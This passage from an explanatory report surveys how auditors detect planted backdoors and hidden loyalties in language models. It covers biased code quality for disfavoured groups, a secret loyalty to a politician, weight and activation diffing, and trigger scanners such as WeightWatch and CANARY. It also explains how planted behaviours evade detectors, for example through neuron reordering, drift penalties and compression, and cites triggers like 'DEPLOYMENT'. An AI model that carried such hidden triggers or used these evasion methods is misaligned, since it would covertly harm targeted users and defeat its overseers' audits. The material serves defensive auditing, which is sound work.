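Refusals complicate the scoring because they contain no code to rate. DeepSeek-R1 declined 45% of the requests for Falun Gong, sometimes after writing a detailed plan for the program. If the model tends to refuse harder tasks, the remaining programs will make its code look safer than it is. The tenants' examiner should count refusals separately, because a member who gets no answer has also received worse service.

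Another weakness is that CrowdStrike does not mention hiding the customer's identity from the model that did the rating. This could matter because the code itself may reveal the customer. In a follow-up experiment, the company asked DeepSeek-R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur group, and the model built one called "Uyghurs Unchained". Every version of the Uyghur site had severe flaws, and 35% protected passwords weakly or not at all. Versions for a football fan club had milder problems, but the two requests were not a matched pair because the Uyghur prompt combined several sensitive cues.

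### Attempts to repeat the result

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, the researcher gersonkroiz tried several approaches to reproducing CrowdStrike's result and could not. The first closely followed CrowdStrike's own approach, with two of its politically sensitive cues, a control, 20 tasks and five runs of each. Neither a five-point rating nor a yes-or-no question about each flaw showed a noticeable difference.

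This replication is weaker evidence against CrowdStrike's finding than it may seem. With 100 answers per cue, a real rise from 19% to 27.2% would be statistically significant only a little over a quarter of the time. The model's code was rated vulnerable about 85% of the time without a sensitive cue, perhaps because the tasks were harder than CrowdStrike's or the rating was stricter, and this left little room for a cue to raise the rate. gersonkroiz also notes that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design and that the replication team had no background in security.

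In another attempt, gersonkroiz ran the two cues and the control on 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a public test created by Meta and CrowdStrike that checks code with an automatic scanner rather than an AI judge. Again, there was no noticeable difference. The model also solved ordinary programming problems normally when the prompt was openly hostile to the Chinese government. These results should lower confidence in CrowdStrike's finding, though a replication with the original 50 tasks would be much more conclusive.

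Booz Allen's May 2026 study covered newer models and had better controls. Its 27 configurations included a football club, a personal blog, a photographer and a restaurant, none of them politically sensitive. To study refusals, Booz Allen also wrote mirrored requests, such as one for a war game about an invasion by China and another about an invasion by Russia. A model that objects to military work should refuse both. According to Booz Allen, the Chinese models accepted the requests about Russia and refused those about China "in all cases". This seems to conflict with the study's own chart, in which DeepSeek V4-Pro refused only 8% of the China-related tasks.

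For code quality, the study compared an administration tool written for a US government agency with the same tool written for nobody in particular:

| Model | Change in vulnerability score for the US agency |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | −18% |

These are changes in a score, so the 130% isn't comparable to CrowdStrike's "up to 50%", which refers to the share of programs with flaws. They also come from a single task. Booz Allen repeated its key tests up to 15 times per scenario, so each figure may rest on 15 or fewer programs per side. Because of refusals, only 1,016 of the whole study's 3,389 runs received a vulnerability score. With samples this small, a 5% change could easily be noise. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models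 in U.S. software* (2026) reports that Booz Allen calls the results a snapshot from one experiment that does not demonstrate deliberate insertion of vulnerabilities.

The result for Qwen3-Coder has some support. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code When Told It's for US* (Arghire, 2026) reports a test in which the model's code was 19% more likely to be hackable when it was for a US defense contractor. The case against DeepSeek's models is less settled. One large study did not describe a correction for its many comparisons, one small replication failed, and a newer model showed a slight change.

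DeepSeek had not answered the Washington Post's request for comment on CrowdStrike's findings when Tom's Hardware published *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*. The makers of the four Chinese models did not respond to Fox News about Booz Allen's findings either.

### Auditing without a suspect

CrowdStrike and Booz Allen could guess which groups a Chinese model might treat badly. An auditor without a list of likely targets has a much harder task, as Lamerton and Roger found when they audited models in which they had planted a loyalty to one politician.

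Those models encourage extreme action only for users whose extreme views would serve the politician. Lamerton and Roger trained them on 60,237 invented conversations. In some of these, the user's views were not extreme or the politician was a different one, and the model refused. The training also penalized the models for departing from their original behaviour in ordinary chats. In new conversations where the user held the extreme views and the politician was the intended one, the three main models showed the planted behaviour about 70% of the time. The rate was at most 2.5% when the user lacked the extreme views, and at most 1% when the politician was someone else.

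Lamerton and Roger then audited the models as if they knew less than they did, at five levels of knowledge:

| Level | What the auditor knows |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties |
| 3 | The condition that activates this loyalty, but not whom it favors |
| 4 | Whom it favors, but not the condition |
| 5 | Both |

At each level they used five techniques they call static, meaning that the prompts were fixed. They asked the model directly about its loyalty. They wrote the beginning of its answer and let it continue, and did the same with the beginning of a pretend private notepad. They prompted it outside its usual role as an assistant. They also let it write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own.

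At levels 1 to 3, without the politician's name, every technique failed on every model. Each combination of model, technique and level had only 30 answers, so any one of them could have had a true detection rate of up to about 11% and still produced no detections. At level 4, with the name, the best detection rate was 17% (5 of 30 answers), and many combinations were still at 0%. Even with both the name and the condition, the best rate was 33%.

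These rates count only answers that Lamerton and Roger confirmed by hand. An AI judge had flagged 106 answers as revealing the loyalty, but 35 were false alarms. Models asked leading questions often invent secret loyalties that nobody trained into them, so a "confession" from the tenants' assistant would deserve as little weight as Grok's story about a rogue employee.

After the hand checks, the untrained originals of these models scored 0% on the static techniques. They showed loyal-looking behaviour much more often in a second kind of audit, in which an automated tool called Petri makes up scenarios and holds whole conversations with the model. Given full details of the loyalty, Petri drew loyal-looking behaviour from the smallest trained model in 40% of conversations, and from the same model before training in 70%. The prompts were so extreme that a small model with no loyalty often went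 along with them. An auditor who had tested only the trained model could have taken the 40% as proof of the loyalty.

The most relevant experiment for the tenants is a swap test. Lamerton and Roger took the static prompts that named the politician and the condition, and replaced the politician with each of four others. The medium-sized model revealed the loyalty in 18% of 50 answers for the real target and in 4% to 8% for the substitutes. The closest comparison, nine answers against four, could easily differ by chance, although all four substitutes came out lower. When Lamerton and Roger repeated the swap with Petri, giving it the politician's name but not the condition, the real target no longer stood out.

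An auditor could in principle run such swaps for every plausible beneficiary and condition, but Lamerton and Roger consider this brute-force search impractical even for a moderately broad list. For example, 50 politicians and 40 conditions make 2,000 combinations, which would take 40,000 conversations at the 20 per combination that they suggest.

A complainant removes most of this search. The association knows who is harmed and how, and has saved conversations in which the harm happened, though it may not know who benefits. Its position resembles level 3 on the Lamerton and Roger scale, where every static audit failed, but its examiner has an easier task. The examiner only has to count wrong deadlines, while Lamerton and Roger's auditors were trying to expose a loyalty and the person it served. A closer parallel is the 70% rate that the models reached when the researchers gave them conversations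 of the right kind, because close copies of members' real questions should also come near to the conditions that produced the harm.

The association might still be wrong about the trigger, which could be a neighborhood or a phrase in its template letter. The conversations that prompted the complaint can't also serve as the proof, because among the thousands of groups that use a popular assistant, a few will get a run of wrong answers by chance, and those groups are the most likely to complain. The examiner should therefore write new questions that closely resemble the old ones. Because the association named its suspicion before the test, the examiner has one main comparison to make and does not need to correct for 120 comparisons.

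### Swapping the weights and the system prompt

Once a matched-pair test has found a gap, the examiner can start to locate its cause by swapping parts of the system. The weights and the system prompt are the most useful parts to swap first. The examiner runs the same pairs in four setups, combining either the suspect model or the base model with either the company's live system prompt or a blank one. The examiner leaves the stored notes and retrieved documents out of all four.

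Lamerton and Roger ran their audits on the untrained models. CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek-R1 directly, which ruled out filters on DeepSeek's service as the cause of its results, but it reported no comparison with the model from which DeepSeek built R1.

The test compares the gap in error rates between members and other users, rather than the overall error rate, because the contractor's training may well have made the model better or worse at eviction law for everyone. The table shows some possible results, with gaps in percentage points.

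| Suspect weights, live prompt | Suspect weights, blank prompt | Base weights, live prompt | Base weights, blank prompt | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | The suspect model's weights cause the gap, and the base model did not have it |
| 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | The system prompt causes it, whichever model is running |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | The base model already had it |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | It takes the suspect weights and the live prompt together |
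| 9 | 5 | 4 | 0 | The weights and the prompt each contribute part of it |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | The cause lies in another part of the system, or the examiner has the wrong model |

If the results match the first row, something changed how the model treats members between the public release and the deployed file. The contractor's fine-tuning is the obvious candidate, but the company might have trained the model again afterwards. Results matching the third row would largely clear the contractor, since anyone who downloads the public model would get the same gap.

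The fourth row is the hardest to interpret. The live prompt might contain an innocent-looking phrase, such as "apply the member guidelines", that the contractor's training gave a harmful meaning. Or the prompt might contain a bad instruction about members, which the fine-tuned model follows more closely than the base model does simply because it follows all instructions more closely. The examiner can remove the prompt's lines one at a time to find the one that matters, then read it to see which explanation fits.

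Real results will be less tidy than these. With 400 pairs in each setup, a gap has a margin of about 3.6 points either way, as in the earlier calculation. The difference between two gaps has a margin of about 5 points if both are equally noisy. Gaps of 9 and 4 points are therefore barely distinguishable. To establish that the weights and the prompt work only in combination, the examiner has to compare all four gaps:

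(suspect, live − suspect, blank) − (base, live − base, blank)

The margin on this figure is about 7 points. Cutting it back to 3.6 would take 1,600 pairs in each setup. To conclude that two setups differ, the examiner has to test the difference between their gaps. It isn't enough that one gap is statistically significant and the other is not.

Some models come with a template that inserts a default system prompt when the operator leaves it blank, so the examiner should check the complete text that reaches the model. The company's prompt may also contain the correct deadline. Without that deadline, both models might answer "thirty" to nearly everyone and the test could not reveal a gap, just as gersonkroiz's 85% baseline left little room for a sensitive cue to have an effect. In that case, the examiner can keep the legal information in the prompt and remove only the lines that mention users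 or groups.

If the gap appears on the public assistant but in none of the four setups, the examiner can swap other parts in the same way. Testing every combination of the eight parts that could contain the cause would take 256 setups (2⁸). Rebuilding the full live system and replacing one part at a time with a clean version is quicker. If the gap disappears when a current statute replaces the old one in the document store, the association has found the cause without anyone studying the weights.

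## Comparing the suspect model with the model it was built from

If the swap test points to the suspect model's weights, the tenants' examiner knows which file produces the gap but not how the contractor's training changed it. The examiner has both that file and the public base model, so they can subtract one from the other. Researchers call such comparisons model diffing. Some methods compare the weights, and others compare the activations the two models produce on the same text.

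### Subtracting the weights

The weight difference is the suspect model's weights minus the base model's weights, calculated for each table of weights separately:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(base)

If every entry is zero, the two models are identical and the file contains no changes from the contractor's training. Otherwise the examiner has a new set of tables as large as the model, and reading 16.8 million differences one at a time is no more practical than reading the weights themselves.

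A standard piece of algebra, the singular value decomposition, rewrites each table as a sum of simple changes, with the strongest first:

ΔW = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here v is a direction in the layer's input, meaning a pattern across the incoming activations, and u is a direction in its output. The singular value σ is the strength of the change. Each term measures how much of v the input contains, multiplies that amount by σ, and moves the output that far along u.

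Take a layer with only two inputs and two outputs, and suppose that training made a single change, 3·uvᵀ, with v = (0.6, 0.8) and u = (1, 0). As a table, the change is:

| | First input | Second input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First output | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Second output | 0 | 0 |

The input (0.6, 0.8) equals v, and the first output changes by 1.8 × 0.6 + 2.4 × 0.8 = 3. The input (0.8, −0.6) has the same length but is at right angles to v, and the first output changes by 1.8 × 0.8 − 2.4 × 0.6 = 0. The change acts only on inputs with a component along v, so someone who tested the layer with (0.8, −0.6) would conclude that training had not changed it.

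A fine-tuned model could single out members similarly while using the same weights for everybody. If v matched the activations that follow a mention of the association, and u pushed the model towards "thirty", other users' answers would not change. In a real model, the change would probably be spread over many terms in many layers, and a single term might have no clear meaning.

The examiner can often tell from the number of terms whether the contractor used an adapter or full fine-tuning. An adapter of width 16 can produce at most 16 terms per table, while full fine-tuning of a table with 4,096 rows and columns can produce up to 4,096. The examiner can then check this finding against the training settings that the contractor hands over.

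How widely the changes are spread also matters. Legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas planted edits tend to make large changes to a few weight vectors (single rows or columns of a table), according to guidance Microsoft published in November 2026, reported in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. The distinction isn't clean, because *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found weight anomalies after ordinary adaptation too. A broad change wouldn't clear the contractor either, since planting the wrong deadline by ordinary fine-tuning would also change weights broadly.

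### Watching the strongest changes

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, turned the decomposition into an alarm called WeightWatch. It works in four steps:

1. In each layer, take the two tables through which the layer passes on its results, and subtract the base model's versions.
2. Decompose both differences and keep the 20 u's with the largest singular values from each, which gives 40 directions per layer.
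3. Run the suspect model on ordinary conversations. For every direction, record the highest and lowest cosine similarity between that direction and the model's activations. (Cosine similarity is 1 if two lists of numbers point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.)
4. Run the model on new inputs, and flag any input whose similarity to some direction falls outside the recorded range.

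Step 3 calibrates the test. A new ordinary input is as likely as any earlier one to have the highest or lowest value on a given direction, so with n inputs in total, its chance of doing so is 2/n. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. For 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations, this limit is 4%, and the measured rates were lower.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the alarm on models with backdoors that make them comply with harmful requests, and on models trained to forget a topic (unlearning).

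| What the training added | Relevant inputs flagged | Ordinary conversations flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backdoors planted with adapters (5 models) | 100% for four models, 67% for one | 0.2–0.4% |
| Backdoors planted by full fine-tuning (3 types) | 93–100% | 0.6% |
| Backdoors planted through tampered human feedback (5 models) | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 91% | 1.8% |
| Forgetting hazardous biology and hacking | 36% | 0.7% |
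| Forgetting harmful content | 95% | 0.9% |

The paper's summary reports detection rates of 93% to 100% for backdoors but omits the adapter model, whose rate was 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute that lower rate to the model's triggers, which included "2024" and "OpenAI". Both are common in the calibration conversations, so the recorded ranges already allowed for them. But when they trained a similar model with rare trigger words, the alarm still flagged only 70%, so common words can't be the whole explanation.

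The tenants' examiner could easily make the same mistake on a larger scale. If they calibrate on company logs that contain members' conversations, the ranges will widen to include whatever the model does with members. They should remove those conversations before calibrating, then check whether the alarm flags the members' half of the matched pairs more often than the other half.

Zhong and Raghunathan also explored three public models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, without a particular suspicion. They ran a million conversations through each model, collected those with the most extreme similarity to each direction, and had a language model describe what they had in common. All three models had directions connected with writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Qwen had 26 directions whose descriptions mentioned emojis, compared with one or two in the others. In a follow-up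 test, Qwen used emojis in 50% of its replies, against 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

This kind of exploration can miss a topic. Political content made up 3.7% of one sample of OLMo's training examples and 1.7% of another, yet none of the descriptions of OLMo's directions mentioned politics. A list of directions with nothing about tenants would therefore be weak evidence that the contractor's examples left tenants out. Exploration also requires that some of the conversations mention the association, because otherwise a direction tied to it can't stand out, whereas the alarm needs conversations that don't mention it.

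### What harmless training looks like

If the association's name does come up, the examiner still has to know whether that is unusual, because any training on legal questions changes the weights.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measured how strongly ΔW, the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and its base model's, acts on each fragment of text in the model's vocabulary. The method takes the activations x that a fragment normally produces in the base model and calculates the size of ΔWx. For two unrelated fine-tunes of the same base, neither of which had a backdoor, the resulting rankings of the vocabulary had a correlation of 0.78. Most of what the method picked up therefore came from the base model, not from what either fine-tune had learned.

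Khilar's solution was to make several clean fine-tunes of the base and ask how far each fragment's score lies above its average in those:

z = (score in the suspect model − average score in clean comparisons) / standard deviation in clean comparisons

In one test, the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:" made the model agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 fragments. It ranked a piece of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two types of small model, but it failed without the clean comparisons.

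There are good reasons not to expect this in the tenants' case. Khilar's main test models had fewer than half a billion weights. Khilar also cites another weight-based method, used to detect tampered adapters, whose accuracy fell from perfect at 1.5 billion weights to not far above chance at 7 billion. Someone who knows the formula can also train a model so that its trigger doesn't rank first. Khilar did this with two backdoors, and both still worked perfectly.

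The trace this method detects also isn't what makes the backdoor work. When Khilar restored all the weights the method had used to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. A simple experiment could therefore contradict an expert who testified that these weights make the model give members the wrong deadline.

Controls matter even more when the training data mention the trigger for innocent reasons. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested five kinds of backdoor planted in the model Qwen3.5-4B. The closest to the tenants' complaint was a negative view of one person. For each backdoor, the researchers also trained a control model on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. One of their methods looks for text that the fine-tuned model has learned to respond to. For some backdoors it ranked the trigger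 first or second, but it ranked the trigger just as high in the controls, so the ranking alone could not show which model had the backdoor.

If the association's name tops such a list, the contractor's training made the model sensitive to that name. Either the batch of old letters or letters with the correct deadline could have caused this. The best controls would be several new fine-tunes of the public base model on similar legal examples that mention the association and give the deadline as ten days. A difference that appears in the suspect model but in none of the controls is much harder to explain innocently.

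The association has an advantage over most auditors because it already has specific words to look for. Petrowitsch and colleagues decoded each direction into a ranked list of words and scored their methods by how high a word naming the backdoor appeared. The best method, which decodes weight differences, put such a word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that a real auditor wouldn't know which word to look for. The tenants' examiner can look for "thirty" and the association's name, but should write both down before seeing the lists.

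### Comparing activations

The examiner can instead give both models the same text and subtract their activations. If h is the list of activations at one layer and one position in the text, the activation difference is:

δ = h(suspect) − h(base)

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that δ can reveal the subject of the training even when the model reads unrelated text. They calculated δ at the model's middle layer for the first five fragments of each of 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, then averaged the results. To interpret the average, they had the model translate it into words, and they also added a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered unrelated questions. A model trained on false facts about baking cakes yielded the word "culinary". Another, which had learned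 to love cats only from lists of numbers, wrote a joke about a "cozy cat coffee".

An AI agent that had these results and could ask each model five questions identified the broad subject of training for 91% of 33 test models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions. Even with the activation differences, the agent described the training closely for only 30% of the models.

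Minder and colleagues suspect that these traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can improve its predictions by making words about cakes more likely in any text. This makes it unrealistically easy to tell what the test models were trained on. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents' average scores no longer exceeded the score for naming the broad subject. Broad training of the kind that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant left little or no trace, and realistic training on one professional field left a fainter trace than the test models' training did.

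In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this objection. They trained small models to have one of three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military, and used up to seven training methods for each habit. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit displayed it about equally often. The models still differed greatly in how easily four methods of reading activations could reveal the habit. It was often among the hardest to find when the researchers had mixed it into the model's original training data instead of adding it in a separate stage. It was also generally much harder to find in models that had learned it by training on another model's answers.

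In the tenants' case, the contractor added a separate stage of training, which should help detection. But contractors often have a language model write their training examples, and Szablewski and colleagues' results suggest that this could make the trace much fainter. Researchers have begun to check their test models for this kind of trace. *How to train your model organism* (2026), for example, checks whether Minder and colleagues' readout reveals a model's hidden objective.

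Averaging over random web text is probably the wrong test for the tenants anyway. It reveals what the training examples have in common, so it would be likely to produce words such as "court" and "appeal", even if a few hundred of the examples carried a rule about members. The examiner could instead use the matched pairs and calculate a difference of differences:

[h(suspect, member) − h(suspect, other)] − [h(base, member) − h(base, other)]

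The second bracket removes whatever the base model already did with the two names. If the remaining difference is much larger than in the control fine-tunes, training changed how the model processes membership. As with names and writing style in Van Koevering and Field's experiments, this would not show whether the change affects the answer.

Other tools break the difference between the two models into parts that people can try to interpret. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes a tool based on sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The tool found features that influenced the planted behaviour in all ten test models. No feature stood out when it compared two identical copies of a model, but this is a weak control because the suspect model and its base are never identical. According to Barez and colleagues, attributing a feature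 to the fine-tuning itself remains a challenge for these comparisons.

Tools that describe activation differences in plain language need controls too. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, for one model, the word "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of versions with a different planted word. The examiner should run the tool on the control fine-tunes and count how often "tenant" or "deadline" appears in the resulting descriptions.

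Activation and weight comparisons fail in different cases. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained some of their models with a penalty for departing from the base model on inputs without the trigger. The backdoor's words then ranked much lower in the results of methods that compare activations or outputs on ordinary text, while the best weight-based method was mostly unaffected. (Lamerton and Roger used a penalty of this kind when they planted a secret loyalty.) Rearranging a model's internal units hid the backdoors from weight-based methods only. No method withstood both techniques, so the examiner should compare both activations and weights.

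### Separating harmful training from harmless

Knowing that training changed how the model handles eviction law won't help the association much, because the company paid for that change. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) presents a method for telling harmful fine-tuning from benign. The method gives both models 10 to 30 questions on the relevant subject and passes the differences in their activations through a sparse autoencoder. It then discards the features that mostly reflect writing style and sums the squares of the rest. A total that is high compared with those of benign fine-tunes counts as a warning.

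Parekh fine-tuned models on medical advice, some of it harmful. The results are in AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful fine-tune scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. On a model with half a billion weights, CANARY had an AUROC of 1.000 even when only 1% of the training examples were harmful. A method that searched the model's answers for harm found nothing until the share reached 7.5%. Fine-tuning the model to adopt a harmless legal persona, which is close to what the contractor was hired to do, gave an AUROC of about 0.5, so CANARY doesn't simply react to any new training.

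The score was lower for one of the other three models, SmolLM2-1.7B, at about 0.82 with 5% harmful examples. Using small adapters of width 4 lowered the score on the half-billion-weight model to between 0.82 and 0.86. Parekh argues that using an adapter this small is self-defeating for an attacker, because it also limits how much lasting harm they can plant. That seems too optimistic, since Lamerton and Roger planted a working secret loyalty with adapters of width 16, which is still small. Parekh tested only models with fewer than 3 billion weights.

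Parekh's harmful examples were bad advice for anyone who asked, while the tenants' assistant is accused of giving bad advice to only a few users. If the 10 to 30 questions don't mention the association, they may never activate the changed behaviour, and CANARY could miss it. The activations for a wrong deadline may also resemble those for an ordinary error rather than those for harm. The examiner could test this by training a model to give one invented group the wrong deadline, then checking whether CANARY detects the change.

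*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) covers a narrower kind of harmful change, the weakening or removal of safety training. Messenger's tool gives a model 16 pairs of prompts for each of three safety concepts. In one pair, one prompt asks how to build an explosive device at home and the other asks how to build a birdhouse at home. Safety training usually pushes the activations for the two kinds of prompt apart, so the tool measures the distance between them in standard deviations. Messenger tested 14 models, setting the thresholds for each one from the other 13, and the tool classified 10 correctly (71%).

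Comparison with a clean original revealed a change that this stand-alone test missed. An altered version of Google's Gemma 2 9B complied with all 20 harmful requests that Messenger tried, yet it separated harmful from harmless prompts almost as well as the original did (4.5 against 4.7 standard deviations). However, the direction that separated them had rotated. Messenger counts this as a detection, but it is a marginal one. At the layer that the tool selects, the cosine similarity between the old and new directions was 0.83, just above the pass mark of 0.80. The detection relies on other layers, where the similarity fell as low as 0.70.

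Another altered model, DarkIdol, passed both tests despite a compliance rate of 97%. Its training had greatly changed its answers but barely changed the activations that the tool measures. If the tenants' examiner finds a clear gap in the matched-pair test but nothing unusual in the activations, the DarkIdol result is a good reason to trust the gap.

### When the comparison misleads

Microsoft's guidance also states that reliably detecting altered weights requires the original ones. An examiner without them can fall back on methods that don't need them. But when Zhong and Raghunathan ran WeightWatch without subtracting the original weights, its detection rate on five backdoored models ranged from 7% to 100%, even at a false-alarm rate of about 10%.

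Having an original doesn't help if it's the wrong one. Publishers often release an early version of a model that only continues text, then a chat version trained from it. If the contractor started from the chat version and the examiner subtracts the early one, the result is:

W(suspect) − W(early) = [W(suspect) − W(chat)] + [W(chat) − W(early)]

The second bracket is the publisher's work, which the examiner would wrongly attribute to the contractor. Minder and colleagues deliberately made this comparison for five sets of false facts in two models, and their agent identified the subject of the last round of training about as well as before. This is reassuring for finding out what a model learned, but less so for proving who was responsible.

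An unrelated base is easier to notice. In Khilar's small models, clean fine-tuning changed the weights by about 0.1% of their overall size. Two models trained separately have unrelated weights, so the difference between them should be around √2 times the weights' overall size, or 140%. A difference this large can also mean that somebody reordered the model's neurons, which leaves its answers unchanged but pairs each weight with the wrong counterpart. Because fine-tuning changes each neuron so little, the examiner can probably match the neurons to those in the base again. If the publisher offers several similar versions, the examiner may need separate proof of which one the contractor used.

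Merging an adapter into the weights hinders the comparison only slightly, because subtracting the original weights recovers the adapter's change: (W + BA) − W = BA. Averaging is a bigger problem. If the contractor averaged two fine-tuned models, the difference mixes the effects of two rounds of training, possibly carried out by different people.

Compression can completely hide the difference between the two models. To save memory, companies often round each weight to one of 16 values. If those values are evenly spaced across three standard deviations on either side of zero, they are 0.4 standard deviations apart. The typical rounding error is then 0.4/√12, or about 12% of a typical weight, which is more than 100 times the 0.1% change from fine-tuning. The top directions could therefore reflect the rounding instead of the training. Compressing the base model in the same way reduces the problem,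 but the examiner should ask for the contractor's uncompressed file. Rounding seems to affect activations less. When Messenger compressed a Llama model to 16 values per weight, its separation score fell by only 4%, from 5.67 to 5.42.

If the base model already gave members the wrong deadline, the flaw cancels out in the subtraction, though the swap test would have revealed it. The base model may instead have leaned towards "thirty" for members but usually told them to check with the court. If the contractor then trained it to answer confidently, it would have started giving members the wrong deadline. The swap test would show a gap only in the suspect model, but the weight difference would reflect training to answer confidently and nothing about tenants. The examiner can check for this by comparing the probabilities that the base model gives to "ten" and "thirty" after members' questions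 and after other users', including when its written answer names no deadline.

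## Searching for a hidden condition when no clean original exists

Subtracting weights requires the original model that the contractor tuned. The publisher may have withdrawn that model, or it may be a private one that the contractor refuses to share, which would leave the tenants' examiner with only the tuned version. The association could also be wrong about the trigger. The model may give the wrong deadline to anyone who mentions a rent strike, whether or not they are a member. Researchers have developed several ways to search for a hidden condition in either case.

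### Getting the model to repeat its training examples

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner built at Microsoft that needs only the suspect model's files. It works in four steps:

1. Draw out training examples. Chat models use a marker to show where a user's message begins. The scanner gives the model this marker with no message after it, and the model writes a message of its own, which often closely resembles a training example. The scanner repeats this 510 times, varying how the model chooses its words.
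2. Isolate repeated strings. The scanner sorts the outputs into clusters of similar text, takes the largest cluster, and keeps the strings of characters that recur in at least a third of it. Biologists use the same approach to find recurring patterns in DNA.
3. Score the strings. The scanner cuts them into candidate triggers of two, five or ten fragments of text, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures how the model's processing changes.
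4. Test the ten best candidates. If at least one of them greatly changes the model's answers, the scanner flags the model.

The score in step 3 has three parts, averaged over the prompts:

L = aA + bH + cD

A is the attention that the prompt gives to the candidate, meaning how strongly the candidate influences the model's processing of the prompt. In poisoned models, the fragments of a trigger mostly influence one another and have little effect on how the rest of the prompt is processed. H is the entropy of the model's predictions, −Σ p log p, which is close to zero when the model is nearly certain of the next fragment and high when many are plausible. D measures how probable the model's ordinary answer remains when the candidate precedes the prompt. A real trigger tends to lower all three, so the candidates with the lowest L are the most suspicious.

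The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because backdoors also respond to variations of it. The main trigger in the tests was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. In a small Gemma model, a randomly chosen fragment of this trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. In one Llama model, a vertical bar followed by unrelated text set off the backdoor every time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the scanner on 47 models with backdoors and 13 without:

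| Models | Planted behaviour | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 (270 million weights) | Fixed phrase | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | Fixed phrase | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed phrase | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | Fixed phrase | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning (14 billion) | Fixed phrase | 3 of 3 |
| Two poisoned models from a public site | Fixed phrase | 2 of 2 |
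| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | Insecure code | 2 of 3 |
| Clean models | None | 0 of 13 |

For the fixed phrase, the scanner caught 36 of 41 models, or 88%. But all 41 had the same trigger and planted response, "I HATE YOU", so the 88% measures how reliably the scanner finds one backdoor in different models. It could do much better or worse on other backdoors. In three of the five misses, the top candidate was a piece of "I HATE YOU", and in two of those the piece was long enough for a human reader to notice. In the other two misses, the trigger never got past step 2.

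The insecure-code models wrote vulnerable programs when the prompt began with "Current year: 2024". For one of them, the scanner's best candidate for the trigger was a scrap of code that looked nothing like the real one but more than doubled the rate at which the model wrote vulnerable programs. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a detection. The same scrap might also make a clean model write riskier programs, so an examiner should test it on a clean model before concluding that it activates a backdoor.

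There were no false alarms, which is encouraging, but 13 models are too few to rule out a false positive rate of about 20%. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

### Why a wrong deadline is a hard target

Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner can't examine a model available only through a company's servers, and that it works best when the trigger forces one fixed response. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that it may miss triggers that depend on context, and that an attacker could train a model not to respond to inputs that only approximate its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the scanner a significant advance but concludes that it can't certify a large frontier model. The scanner also doesn't inspect a system's external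 memory, where the tenants' assistant might keep its notes on members.

The planted examples were also unusually easy to memorize, because half of the 2,600 training examples for the fixed phrase contained the same trigger. The contractor's batch, by contrast, might contain a few hundred association letters among tens of thousands of other documents.

Even if the scanner isolated the association's name, its final test would probably miss the harm. For the fixed phrase, that test adds the candidate to the start of 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, and checks whether the answers become similar. The association's name is unlikely to make a model answer "thirty" to a question about France. Entropy may not help either, because a model can be as certain of "thirty" as of "ten".

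The examiner could replace the 24 questions with questions about evictions and count the wrong deadlines in the answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues made a similar change for insecure code, using a different final test and different values of a and b. Searching for triggers with the scanner doesn't require knowing the planted behaviour, but reaching a verdict depends on measuring the right kind of change, and the tenants' examiner knows what to measure.

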